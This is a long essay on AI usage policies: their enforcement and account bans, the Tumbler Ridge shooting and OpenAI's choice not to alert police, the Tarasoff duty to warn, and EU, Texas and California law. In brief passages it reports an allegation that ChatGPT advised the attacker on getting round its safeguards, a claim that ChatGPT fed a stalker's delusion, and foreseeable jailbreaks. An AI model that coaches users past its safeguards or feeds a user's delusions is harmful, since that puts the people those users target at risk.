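A ban applies to an account, and the person behind it may come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that it had already disrupted. OpenAI blocks access from China, but the propagandists in its June 2026 report got in with VPNs, which hide a user's location. Identity checks make returning harder, and Anthropic began requiring them for some users in April 2026. But having to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot will also put off some people who have done nothing wrong. A ban also doesn't stop what the user is planning. OpenAI closed the shooter's account months before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

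Resold access is harder to police. The group that Microsoft sued sold access to other customers' accounts. Microsoft saw a legitimate customer's name, but the people writing the prompts had never agreed to any terms. The customer had done nothing except let a password leak, so closing the account would punish the wrong person, although Microsoft can change the password and look for the thieves.

Business customers pose a different difficulty, because many have good reasons to keep their data private. A hospital doesn't want a developer's staff reading its patients' records. Some developers therefore offer "zero data retention", meaning they don't store the customer's prompts and outputs. Software can still check each request as it passes through, but nobody can look back later and notice that a series of innocent-looking requests made up one fraud. The developer therefore has to trust the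 customer to watch its own users. Henderson and Lemley point to the same conflict in ordinary accounts, where monitoring for misuse means examining conversations that may be confidential.

Enforcement is weakest for developers of open-weight models, although Klyman found that they list more prohibitions on average. They learn of a breach only if the results of the misuse become public and someone traces them to the model. They would then have to identify the user and win a lawsuit despite the difficulties Henderson and Lemley describe.

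On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that hacking software had become widely available and that attackers were combining it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which other programs use a model.) A usage policy does very little about either, because nobody monitors the open models and the resellers' customers hide behind other people's accounts.

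The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and gaining no new abilities from these tools. That is somewhat reassuring, but it's also a reason not to expect too much from bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people the company investigates seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models for different stages of their work. A ban by one company therefore only makes their work less convenient.

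Bans still help against casual offenders, such as a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate but can't run an image generator on his own computer. They do much less against a well-funded criminal gang.

### The dispute with the Department of War

In early 2026 a written prohibition had a great deal of force. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, but would not let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons. The department said it did not intend to do either, but wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and wouldn't let a supplier decide otherwise. It labelled Anthropic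 a "supply chain risk", and by 9 March Anthropic had sued the administration over the label, as Michigan Public's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports.

The department would have had no reason to fight the limits if they had no effect. They mattered because the department was an identifiable customer that had read the terms and preferred changing them openly to breaking them in secret, and because Anthropic was willing to lose the business. None of this applies to a man who pays for a voice-cloning tool with a stolen credit card and uses it to copy a stranger's voice.

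The department had a serious argument. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators than companies decide what people may do with AI, and an elected government might say the same about its army. But a company that declines to supply something isn't making law for anyone else. The department could still buy from another developer, so Anthropic's limits controlled how Claude was used but not what the army did. This would be different if only one company could supply the AI.

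### Only a disclaimer?

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight image generator under a licence that forbids fake nudes of real people. It knows some people will make them anyway, that it will never learn who they are, and that it wouldn't sue them if it did. Such a rule is arguably only a disclaimer, because it doesn't stop anybody and mainly gives the developer something to quote afterwards.

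A ban on misuse may even do harm if people mistake it for a safeguard. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta mentioned its guides to responsible use and the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy forbids. Henderson and Lemley quote this answer and urge policymakers to treat promises of private enforcement with caution. They also quote a better answer from Stability AI, which started with what it had done to the model, such as filtering unsafe images out of the training data, and mentioned the licence last.

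Some companies don't enforce even the rules they could. Henderson and Lemley cite research which found that models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice although their developers' terms restricted it. Those developers ran the models themselves and could have trained them to refuse. Perhaps they were right not to, since people benefit from such advice. But then they should have changed the rule, because keeping it only puts the blame on users for doing what the company willingly allowed.

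The other view is that a rule can be worth having even if its author can't catch the people who break it. Most users aren't criminals, and some want to know the limits. A hospital choosing an open-weight model will have a lawyer read the licence, and if the licence forbids a use, the hospital will probably avoid that use even if nobody checks. Many people also follow rules that nobody enforces, such as not littering on an empty beach, because the rule reminds them of a good reason to act that way.

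A published rule also makes bans fairer. Without one, a company that closed an account for cloning voices would be punishing the customer for breaking a rule it had never stated. Publishing a rule also commits the company in public, which exposes it to charges of hypocrisy but is still better than having no rule. When Grok made sexualised pictures of children, journalists could point out that this appeared to violate xAI's own policy. Employees can also cite the policy when they argue for a safeguard their manager doesn't want.

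I think each view is right about different users, because a rule, like a warning label, mostly helps people who mean well. A developer may fairly cite its policy when asked whether it told honest users what they needed to know. But it may not count the policy as protection against the fraudster or the boy with the photograph unless it can show that it catches people like them.

Whether a usage policy can be enforced matters most before an open-weight release, because the developer can't correct the decision to release later. The developer should estimate the harm by assuming that everyone who wants to break the licence will do so without consequences. The release is justified if it would still be worthwhile on that assumption, and a prohibition in the licence can't justify it otherwise.

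Companies could also state, beside each prohibition in a usage policy, whether they train the model to refuse such requests, look for violations, act only on complaints or do nothing. Users would know what to expect, and regulators would be less likely to mistake an unenforced rule for a safeguard. Criminals would also learn from this, so a company might have to be vague about how it detects misuse, but it could still say whether it tries to.

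## What a company owes once it has found misuse

A company that looks for breaches of its usage policy will sometimes discover that a customer may be about to hurt somebody. It can close the account, which is usually the strongest penalty in the policy, but that may not make the person in danger any safer. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over a case like this.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff then reviewed the account and closed it for breaking the usage policy. They also considered telling the police but did not, because they found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. The Logic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees had discussed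 alerting the Canadian police.

The teenager opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed this account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. Eleven days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the earlier ban. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Newsday, 2026).

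The disputes are about how much OpenAI knew and how it made its decision. The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker shot three times, sued first, in a British Columbia court in March. *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes their allegation that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan mass killing. In April seven families, including Maya's, sued in federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

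*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the chats a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and that public relations played no part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon did not say whether the investigators had recommended telling the police. British Columbia sued later that month, also alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected such a recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

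In September, OpenAI argued that the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental-health care, gun laws and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument is about where to hold the trial, and OpenAI could win it without showing that it had done enough.

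OpenAI also wanted to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for the parts about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her order doesn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent, but the logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were.

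### After the ban

OpenAI enforced its usage policy in June 2025, and its staff learned about the teenager by doing so. They therefore had to make a decision that a less watchful company would never have faced.

Banning a user withdraws the company's own help, which is the least it owes, and also stops the company from seeing what the person is doing. A landlord who finds explosives in a tenant's flat and evicts him without telling anybody has made his own building safer, but the tenant still has the explosives and nobody is watching him.

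The families have asked for a court order requiring OpenAI to keep out anyone it has banned for violent misuse. This request is easy to defend, because a ban does little if the user can return with another e-mail address. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return. A woman who says a ChatGPT user stalked her makes a similar complaint in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, as the woman who lent her car to a drunk friend did. The user was in custody but due for release, and her lawyers argued that he would become more dangerous if he regained access to ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

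The Tumbler Ridge families also want OpenAI to alert the police whenever its systems identify someone who poses a "real-world risk of violence". This demand is much more controversial, and the closest precedent involves a therapist.

### The duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, allegedly told his psychologist that he would kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly, thought him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that no one take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her soon after she came home.

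Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, Tobriner (1976) wrote for the California Supreme Court that they had grounds for a case against the therapists. Under the ruling, a therapist who decides that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or who should decide this by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The psychologist in this case had told the police, but that might not have been enough, because nobody had warned Tarasoff.

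American law doesn't usually require people to control another person or warn others about them. It makes an exception when someone has a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the potential victim, and Tobriner held that treating a patient creates one. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar, so the claim against them failed.

Most states have since adopted some version of the rule. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 that require therapists to warn or protect people, 17 that only permit it, and four that do neither. A therapist in California now meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

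### How far an AI company resembles a therapist

Many people tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a therapist, and some use one because they can't afford a therapist. If a user confides a plan to hurt somebody, the company may be the only other party with a record of it. Phoning the police takes a few minutes, and the intended victims would certainly want someone to do it.

Lior thinks courts could extend the duty to AI companies. She argues that this may even be easier than imposing it on therapists, who had to break a professional promise of confidentiality, because technology companies have weaker obligations to keep secrets. This seems the weakest of her reasons. A user who tells ChatGPT about his marriage or his depression has as much to lose from disclosure as a patient does, and his weaker legal protection is a poor reason to reduce it further.

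The company's best reply is that it hardly knows its users. A therapist examines a patient and forms a judgment using years of training, whereas a moderator may see only a few pages from a stranger. It would be strange to say that OpenAI has a therapist's relationship with hundreds of millions of people. Colin Doyle, a law professor quoted by LMU, says that the American legal system generally "disfavors" holding companies responsible for other people's independent acts.

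But by the time OpenAI closed the teenager's account, its staff had read her conversations and had to choose what to do about her in particular. They had also been asked to decide whether she was dangerous enough to report, which is close to the judgment that *Tarasoff* requires of therapists. A company that takes on such decisions should make them with reasonable skill, and OpenAI now uses mental-health and behavioural experts in difficult cases.

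Another difference is that Poddar's victim was easy to identify, while a chatbot user may talk about violence without mentioning anyone in particular. Lior notes that later courts have disagreed about how closely the danger must be connected to a particular victim. Even when a company can't identify a victim to warn, it can give the police the user's details.

The special relationship matters less in morality than in law. Someone who overhears a stranger on a train planning to shoot people at a school ought to call the police, even if no law requires it. An AI company has at least as much reason to call, because the conversation is with its own product. If the product also helped the user prepare, the company is more than a witness and could owe an ordinary duty of care for dangers its own conduct created. The families also allege this, and the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT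 advised the attacker on how to get round its safeguards. OpenAI has said that it has a zero-tolerance policy for using its tools to assist in violence, but that doesn't show what ChatGPT did.

### Florida State University

OpenAI has a different defence in Florida, where a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say he had asked ChatGPT for advice. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the men he killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI denied any wrongdoing. Reese Gourley, who survived the attack, sued in August (Cross, 2026).

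OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss Joshi's suit over the shooting, partly on the grounds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360. It also invokes the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's reply that the amendment does not excuse the company's conduct. A judge has to decide between these arguments.

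"Could not have known" might mean that nobody at OpenAI had read the gunman's conversations. That would be true of nearly every user, and it would excuse a company that never reads anything. The phrase might also mean that no reasonable monitoring system would have picked him out, which would be a much better defence, but OpenAI could establish it only by comparing his conversations with what its software could detect.

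### The incentive not to look

Suppose two companies run similar chatbots. One scans conversations for threats, has staff read the worst ones, and bans a user without telling the police. The other doesn't scan anything. The banned user and a user of the second chatbot then attack people. If a company owes a duty only when it knows of a danger, the first company may have to pay the victims and the second will not, although the first was more careful.

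Lior warns that too broad a duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring. Monitoring also produces evidence that can hurt a company in court. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who used Google's Gemini chatbot, killed himself in October 2025. His father's lawsuit alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that the company did not restrict it. Without those flags, his father would find it harder to show that Google should have stepped in.

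Companies also get sued for reviewing users' conversations. Two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI in a proposed class action of misleading them about their privacy, because "strangers" at other firms review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A lawyer concerned only with the company's legal risk might well advise it to review as little as possible.

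The legal doctrine of wilful blindness partly answers this question. Under it, a man paid $5,000 to carry a stranger's suitcase across a border cannot defend himself by saying he was careful never to open it. Lior expects courts to reject the same defence from AI companies now that the danger of serious harm is clear.

The doctrine would cover a manager who told staff not to open a flagged conversation because reading it might oblige them to act. But it probably wouldn't cover a company that never built a monitoring system, because that company would have no suspicion about a particular user that it was avoiding confirming.

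There is a good case for a duty to look for misuse as well as a duty to act on it. The chemical supplier that didn't check its customers was to blame even though it knew nothing about the one who made a bomb. *Tarasoff* already imposes a similar duty, since a therapist is liable for missing a danger that a competent therapist would have noticed. Legislators can require monitoring, but a court could reach a similar result by asking whether a reasonable company of that size, with that kind of product, would have detected the threat.

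The duty would remove the perverse incentive only if companies that looked were also protected from liability for honest mistakes. Tobriner wrote that "proof, aided by hindsight" that a therapist judged wrongly isn't enough to show negligence. If courts gave AI companies the same latitude, a company that looked carefully and made a reasonable mistake would not be liable, while one that chose not to look might be.

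The duty should also be narrow. A company would have to read almost everything to find every breach of its policy, and most breaches don't justify that. It could search only for the most serious harms, such as killing and child abuse, and have software do the first reading. Lior suggests something like this, with staff seeing only what the software flags. The duty couldn't apply to developers of open-weight models, who can't see how people use them.

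Some people object to any such duty. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the Canadian privacy advocate Sharon Polsky asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Lior adds that requiring American companies to search conversations may raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. These are good reasons to keep the state away from conversations that nobody has flagged, but much weaker reasons for a company to stay silent once an employee has read a credible threat to kill someone.

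### When to tell the police

OpenAI has changed its standard for reporting users to the police. In June 2025 it looked for "credible and imminent" planning. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. She said OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. But in April 2026 the company still told the public that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk", so the way staff apply the standard has changed more than its wording.

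It is doubtful that a threat should have to be imminent before a company reports it. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who correctly predicted it might not have called it imminent. Similarly, Poddar killed Tarasoff more than two months after saying he would do so when she came home from Brazil. Imminence matters less when a company is deciding whether to pass on a name than when the police are deciding whether to break down a door, because the police would have time to find out more after receiving the name.

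The case for a high threshold is that most people who write about violence never commit any. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are really planning a mass attack. (All these numbers are invented.) Its software flags 80 of the planners and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Staff then read the flagged conversations and decide which to report:

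| What the company reports | Real planners | Harmless people | Harmless people per planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 80 | 10,000 | 125 |
| Only what passes a strict review | 60 | 100 | About 2 |
| Only what passes a looser review | 72 | 1,000 | About 14 |

The looser review finds 12 more planners than the strict one and sends the police to 900 more harmless people, or 75 for each extra planner. If only one planner in ten would have carried out an attack, each attack would have killed five people, and the police always stopped the attack, they would save one life for every 150 extra visits to harmless people.

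Many people would accept 150 awkward police visits to save a life. They would be less sure if the officers came armed and at night, because some of the people visited would be mentally ill or terrified, and someone could die. A report may also affect a person for years, even a novelist who did nothing wrong by asking how a murderer would hide a body. If users come to expect police visits, some will stop confiding in chatbots, including people who might have decided against violence after a calm reply.

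The psychiatrists in *Tarasoff* similarly argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. That was reasonable for therapists with a few dozen patients each, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would make far more mistakes at the same error rate. The better response is to make reports less damaging. A company could pass doubtful cases to a local mental-health team or, as Lior suggests, to an emergency contact the user has named.

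Someone outside the company should probably help decide which cases to report. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". The Canadian government and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. The clinic also points out that OpenAI hadn't published a plan for keeping the promises in O'Leary's letter, and argues that this shows why companies need enforceable obligations.

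Canada also asked OpenAI to reassess the conversations it had flagged over the previous year, and Altman said this was already under way, according to The Logic. The request was sensible, because a company that lowers its threshold for reporting should review the accounts it earlier decided not to report. Some of their users may still be dangerous. O'Leary said the company had worked with experts on new criteria several months before her letter, and therefore before the attack, but she didn't say when staff began using them.

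Like the parental controls that followed the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI's new criteria don't prove that its staff were careless earlier. But if the investigators did recommend telling the police, OpenAI would need a good reason for refusing. Doubt about how serious the threat was, or concern for the user's privacy, might be a good reason, but fear of bad publicity would not. Even if OpenAI had no good reason, the families would have to show that a report would probably have prevented the attack. It might not have, because police can release someone who has been reported to them, as they did with Poddar.

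### Three complaints about one account

The voice-cloning company has an easier decision. Suppose the grandmother was the fraudster's fourth victim. Over the previous month, three unrelated families had complained to the company about calls in a cloned voice, and each had sent a recording that the company could trace to the same account.

After the first complaint, the company doesn't know that the customer is a fraudster, because the family may have made a mistake or a business rival may be trying to get his account closed. But the complaint is a good reason to read the scripts he has typed in, which takes an employee ten minutes and costs perhaps $10. If only one such complaint in ten is justified, and a fraudster who keeps his account steals another $5,000, reading the scripts prevents an average of $500 in losses per complaint. Privacy is a weak objection because the company would be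 looking at one account for a specific reason.

By the third complaint there is very little doubt. If the company has left all three unread to avoid acting, it is wilfully blind. If staff have read them, they should close the account and try to stop the man from opening another with the same card or recordings. They should also tell the three families what they found, keep the scripts and recordings as evidence, and report him to the police. Whether another crime is imminent hardly matters, because he has already committed three. If the account contains other cloned voices, the company should look for clues about who he plans to call next and warn them if it can.

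If the company does none of this and the customer phones the grandmother, he is as guilty as he was before. But the company is now like the gun dealer who heard his customer's threat, because it knew which customer was dangerous and what he was doing. *Cox* protects American suppliers that knew about copyright infringement without intending it, but the grandmother would be suing the company for its own carelessness. Citing its policy against the call would only confirm that the company had grounds to close the account before he phoned her.

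## Laws that divide duties between developer, deployer and user

Courts usually decide what a company owed after somebody has been hurt, but legislators can assign duties in advance. The most detailed attempt is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and was amended in July 2026. A written prohibition moves a duty from one company to another under some of the Act's rules but has very little effect under others.

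Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its work. A bank that offers customers a chatbot under the bank's name is therefore the chatbot's provider, while the company that trained the underlying model is the model's provider. People who use AI for a "personal non-professional activity" aren't deployers, so a boy who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a classmate has no duties under the Act, although he may face criminal punishment.

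### What the system is for

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which *Article 3* on the European Commission's website defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Since the provider writes those documents, it has a lot of influence over its own duties. A company that sells a general writing assistant and rules out recruitment in its usage policy may avoid all the duties it would have as the seller of a recruitment tool.

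Once a system is high-risk, though, forbidding a use doesn't end the provider's responsibility for it. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of such misuse and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, so a warning alone isn't enough. The rule in the Texas tyre case is similar.

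Article 9 doesn't apply to the writing assistant because its provider has ruled out the high-risk use. A prohibition can therefore relieve a company of the duty to plan for people who ignore it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this effect. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes them. For example, a company couldn't rely on a ban on CV screening in its terms if its advertisements showed a recruiter using the system to screen CVs.

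The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Their test covers how consistently a provider states its limits, but not whether it checks that customers respect them. A provider whose documents all exclude recruitment might pass even if half its business customers used its system to screen CVs.

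### The employer who ignores the rule

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* considers a similar hypothetical case, in which Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but someone at a customer's firm starts doing so. The firm has then changed the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that does this becomes the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these rules a "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers without noticing.

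DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reasons that the user of a general system decides its purpose and so may take on a provider's duties. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines purpose by what the provider intends. If the Commission's draft is right, a general assistant sold with no clear exclusions is already high-risk when the customer buys it. A customer who then uses it to screen CVs hasn't changed its purpose and remains a deployer. So whether the usage policy excludes such uses can determine which of the two companies is the provider. This is the clearest case in the Act of a prohibition changing who has which duties.

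When the customer becomes the provider, the original company stops being the provider of that specific system, but it normally has to help its successor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, specifies that it must supply technical documents, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The amendments also allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that fail to do so.

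But the original company owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Under this exception, "this paragraph" does not apply, but the same paragraph also releases the original company from being the provider. Read literally, a company that forbade the use would remain the provider and so be worse off for forbidding it. It is much more likely that the exception removes only the duty to cooperate and hand over documents, because the rest of the sentence mentions no other duty.

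Making the employer responsible seems fair, because it is a business that could have read the policy and chose the forbidden use for its own benefit. But it now has duties that it probably can't perform, because it didn't build the system and the company that did doesn't have to help. The sensible course is to stop using the system this way. If the employer continues, a job applicant may lose an interview because of software that nobody has tested for that purpose.

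Suppose the original company can see that thousands of customers are uploading CVs. Article 25 doesn't require it to act, but it could still train the assistant to decline the task, or at least to warn the employer. If it didn't, a rejected applicant would have good reason to ask why. Article 25 determines who must do the compliance paperwork, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have acted.

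### Deployers who follow the instructions

An employer that buys a proper recruitment tool has duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to:

- use the system according to its instructions
- put competent people in charge of overseeing it
- monitor how it works
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them
- tell the provider and the authorities if it seems dangerous, and stop using it
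- report serious incidents immediately

Here the provider's written instructions have more force than a usage policy. An employer that ignores the instructions for a high-risk system breaks the law, and a public authority can fine it whether or not the provider objects. Violating a usage policy breaks a promise to the provider, which may never find out or care.

The deployer's duties add to those of the provider, which still has to design the system safely and plan for misuse. They also make it easier for each company to do its part, because the deployer sees what happens in practice and has to report it to the provider, which can change the software. Few usage policies ask for such reports.

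None of this is binding yet. The July amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Until the rules apply, the employer's duties come from its contract and other laws, such as anti-discrimination law.

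Real supply chains are also more complicated than the Act's list of roles, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out. A recruitment service might use one company's model, a second company's cloud and a third company's software for reading CVs. A prohibition in the model's terms may pass through two other contracts before reaching the employer, or may not reach the employer at all.

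### Models and the European market

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. Among other things, they must document the model's acceptable-use policies, both for regulators who ask (Annex XI) and for businesses that build on the model (Annex XII).

The Act treats the policy here as information for businesses that build on the model. A business making a medical chatbot, for example, needs to know whether the model's developer forbids medical advice. The annexes don't prescribe what a developer must forbid or require it to report how many violators it has caught. Developers of the most powerful models must do more than describe their prohibitions, because they also have duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took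 more than 10²⁵ basic calculations (European Commission, 2025).

A different kind of prohibition, on using a model in the EU, can move the developer's duties to another company. Freshfields, a law firm, explains this rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Brazilian firm, which builds it into a tutoring app and sells the app in Spain. The American developer is generally the model's provider under EU law, but if it has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU, the Brazilian firm becomes the provider instead.

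This rule makes sense because a developer that doesn't want to sell in Europe shouldn't have to follow European rules when a customer ignores its wishes. The Brazilian firm knew the condition and could have chosen another model. But if it ignores the condition, it owes documents about how somebody else trained the model, and it may have no way to write them. As with the employer, the rule works in practice as an instruction not to do it.

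The exclusion works well only if the developer means it. A developer that quietly collected fees from the Spanish app while pointing to its clause would somewhat resemble the chemical supplier with its "farm use" box. In Freshfields' summary, the test is whether the exclusion was clear, so a developer can pass it with clear wording alone.

### Sexual images

The EU's newest prohibition treats companies' own rules differently. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the ban applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to make such material. It also applies if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider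 observes or hears about.

The preamble lists eight examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, detecting abuse and "usage restrictions". That last term may cover rules in a policy as well as technical limits, so a prohibition probably counts toward compliance. But safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely. A company would struggle to show that a prohibition in its terms had done this.

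A provider must also allow for users who try to get round its safeguards. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published while legislators were still debating the ban, argues that companies that take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems, especially open-source ones. (To jailbreak a model is to trick it into ignoring its safeguards.) The final text partly reflects this view. It doesn't require perfection, and it exempts outcomes that require "significant technical modification". If someone retrains a downloaded model on photographs of an actress, the original developer has probably not broken the ban. But a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website is foreseeable, so a provider can't dismiss it as the user's fault.

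The ban also covers deployers who use a system to make such images, but not accidents or lawful use of a badly protected system. A boy at home isn't a deployer, so in his case only the company whose product he used has a duty under the Act. Legislators plainly rejected the argument for shifting responsibility. Other laws deal with the boy, but his guilt doesn't change the company's duty.

Under the preamble, systems meant to produce intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The voice-cloning company could have used a similar consent check. A box that the uploader ticks wouldn't demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

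The Act protects the grandmother much less. Its ban on intimate images doesn't cover a fake call from jail, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary voice cloning. Providers must mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it, but this doesn't help an elderly woman answering the telephone, because she can't detect the mark herself.

### Texas and California

The Texas legislature passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with certain intentions, such as discriminating unlawfully or inciting people to hurt themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation after receiving notice.

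Under the Act, a defendant also isn't liable if another person uses its AI system in a way the Act prohibits. A company can use this defence whether or not it has a usage policy, although the defence resembles the argument that prohibiting misuse shifts responsibility. It makes sense in a law about intent, since one person's intention isn't another's. It does little to settle whether the company was careless, which is a matter for ordinary negligence law.

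Another Texas defence addresses the incentive not to look for misuse. A company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through, for example, its own adversarial testing or user feedback. Such a company benefits from looking, unlike the company that scanned conversations for threats and then had to answer for what it found.

California's AI Transparency Act sets stricter requirements for contracts. It applies to companies whose AI systems for making images, video or audio have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put hidden marks in the output to show that it came from AI. If they license a system to another business, the contract must require that business to preserve the marking. A company that learns that a licensee has disabled the marking must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The legislature passed the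 Act in 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026.

Suppose the voice-cloning company is large enough to fall under this Act and licenses its software to a maker of musical greeting cards. If the card maker removes the marking and an employee of the voice company finds out on Monday morning, the company has until Friday morning to revoke the licence. Having forbidden the removal in the licence is no defence if the company then does nothing. But the duty begins only when the company learns of the removal, so a company that never tests its licensees' products may never have to revoke anything. Revoking the licence would also achieve little if the software were an open-weight model that the card maker had downloaded.

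Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an AI agent robs a bank after its user asks it to make money, neither the developer nor the user can blame the agent. The statute keeps other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a developer may still tell a jury that the user broke its usage policy. Leaving the AI out of the argument may sometimes hurt users and victims, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' mock trials.

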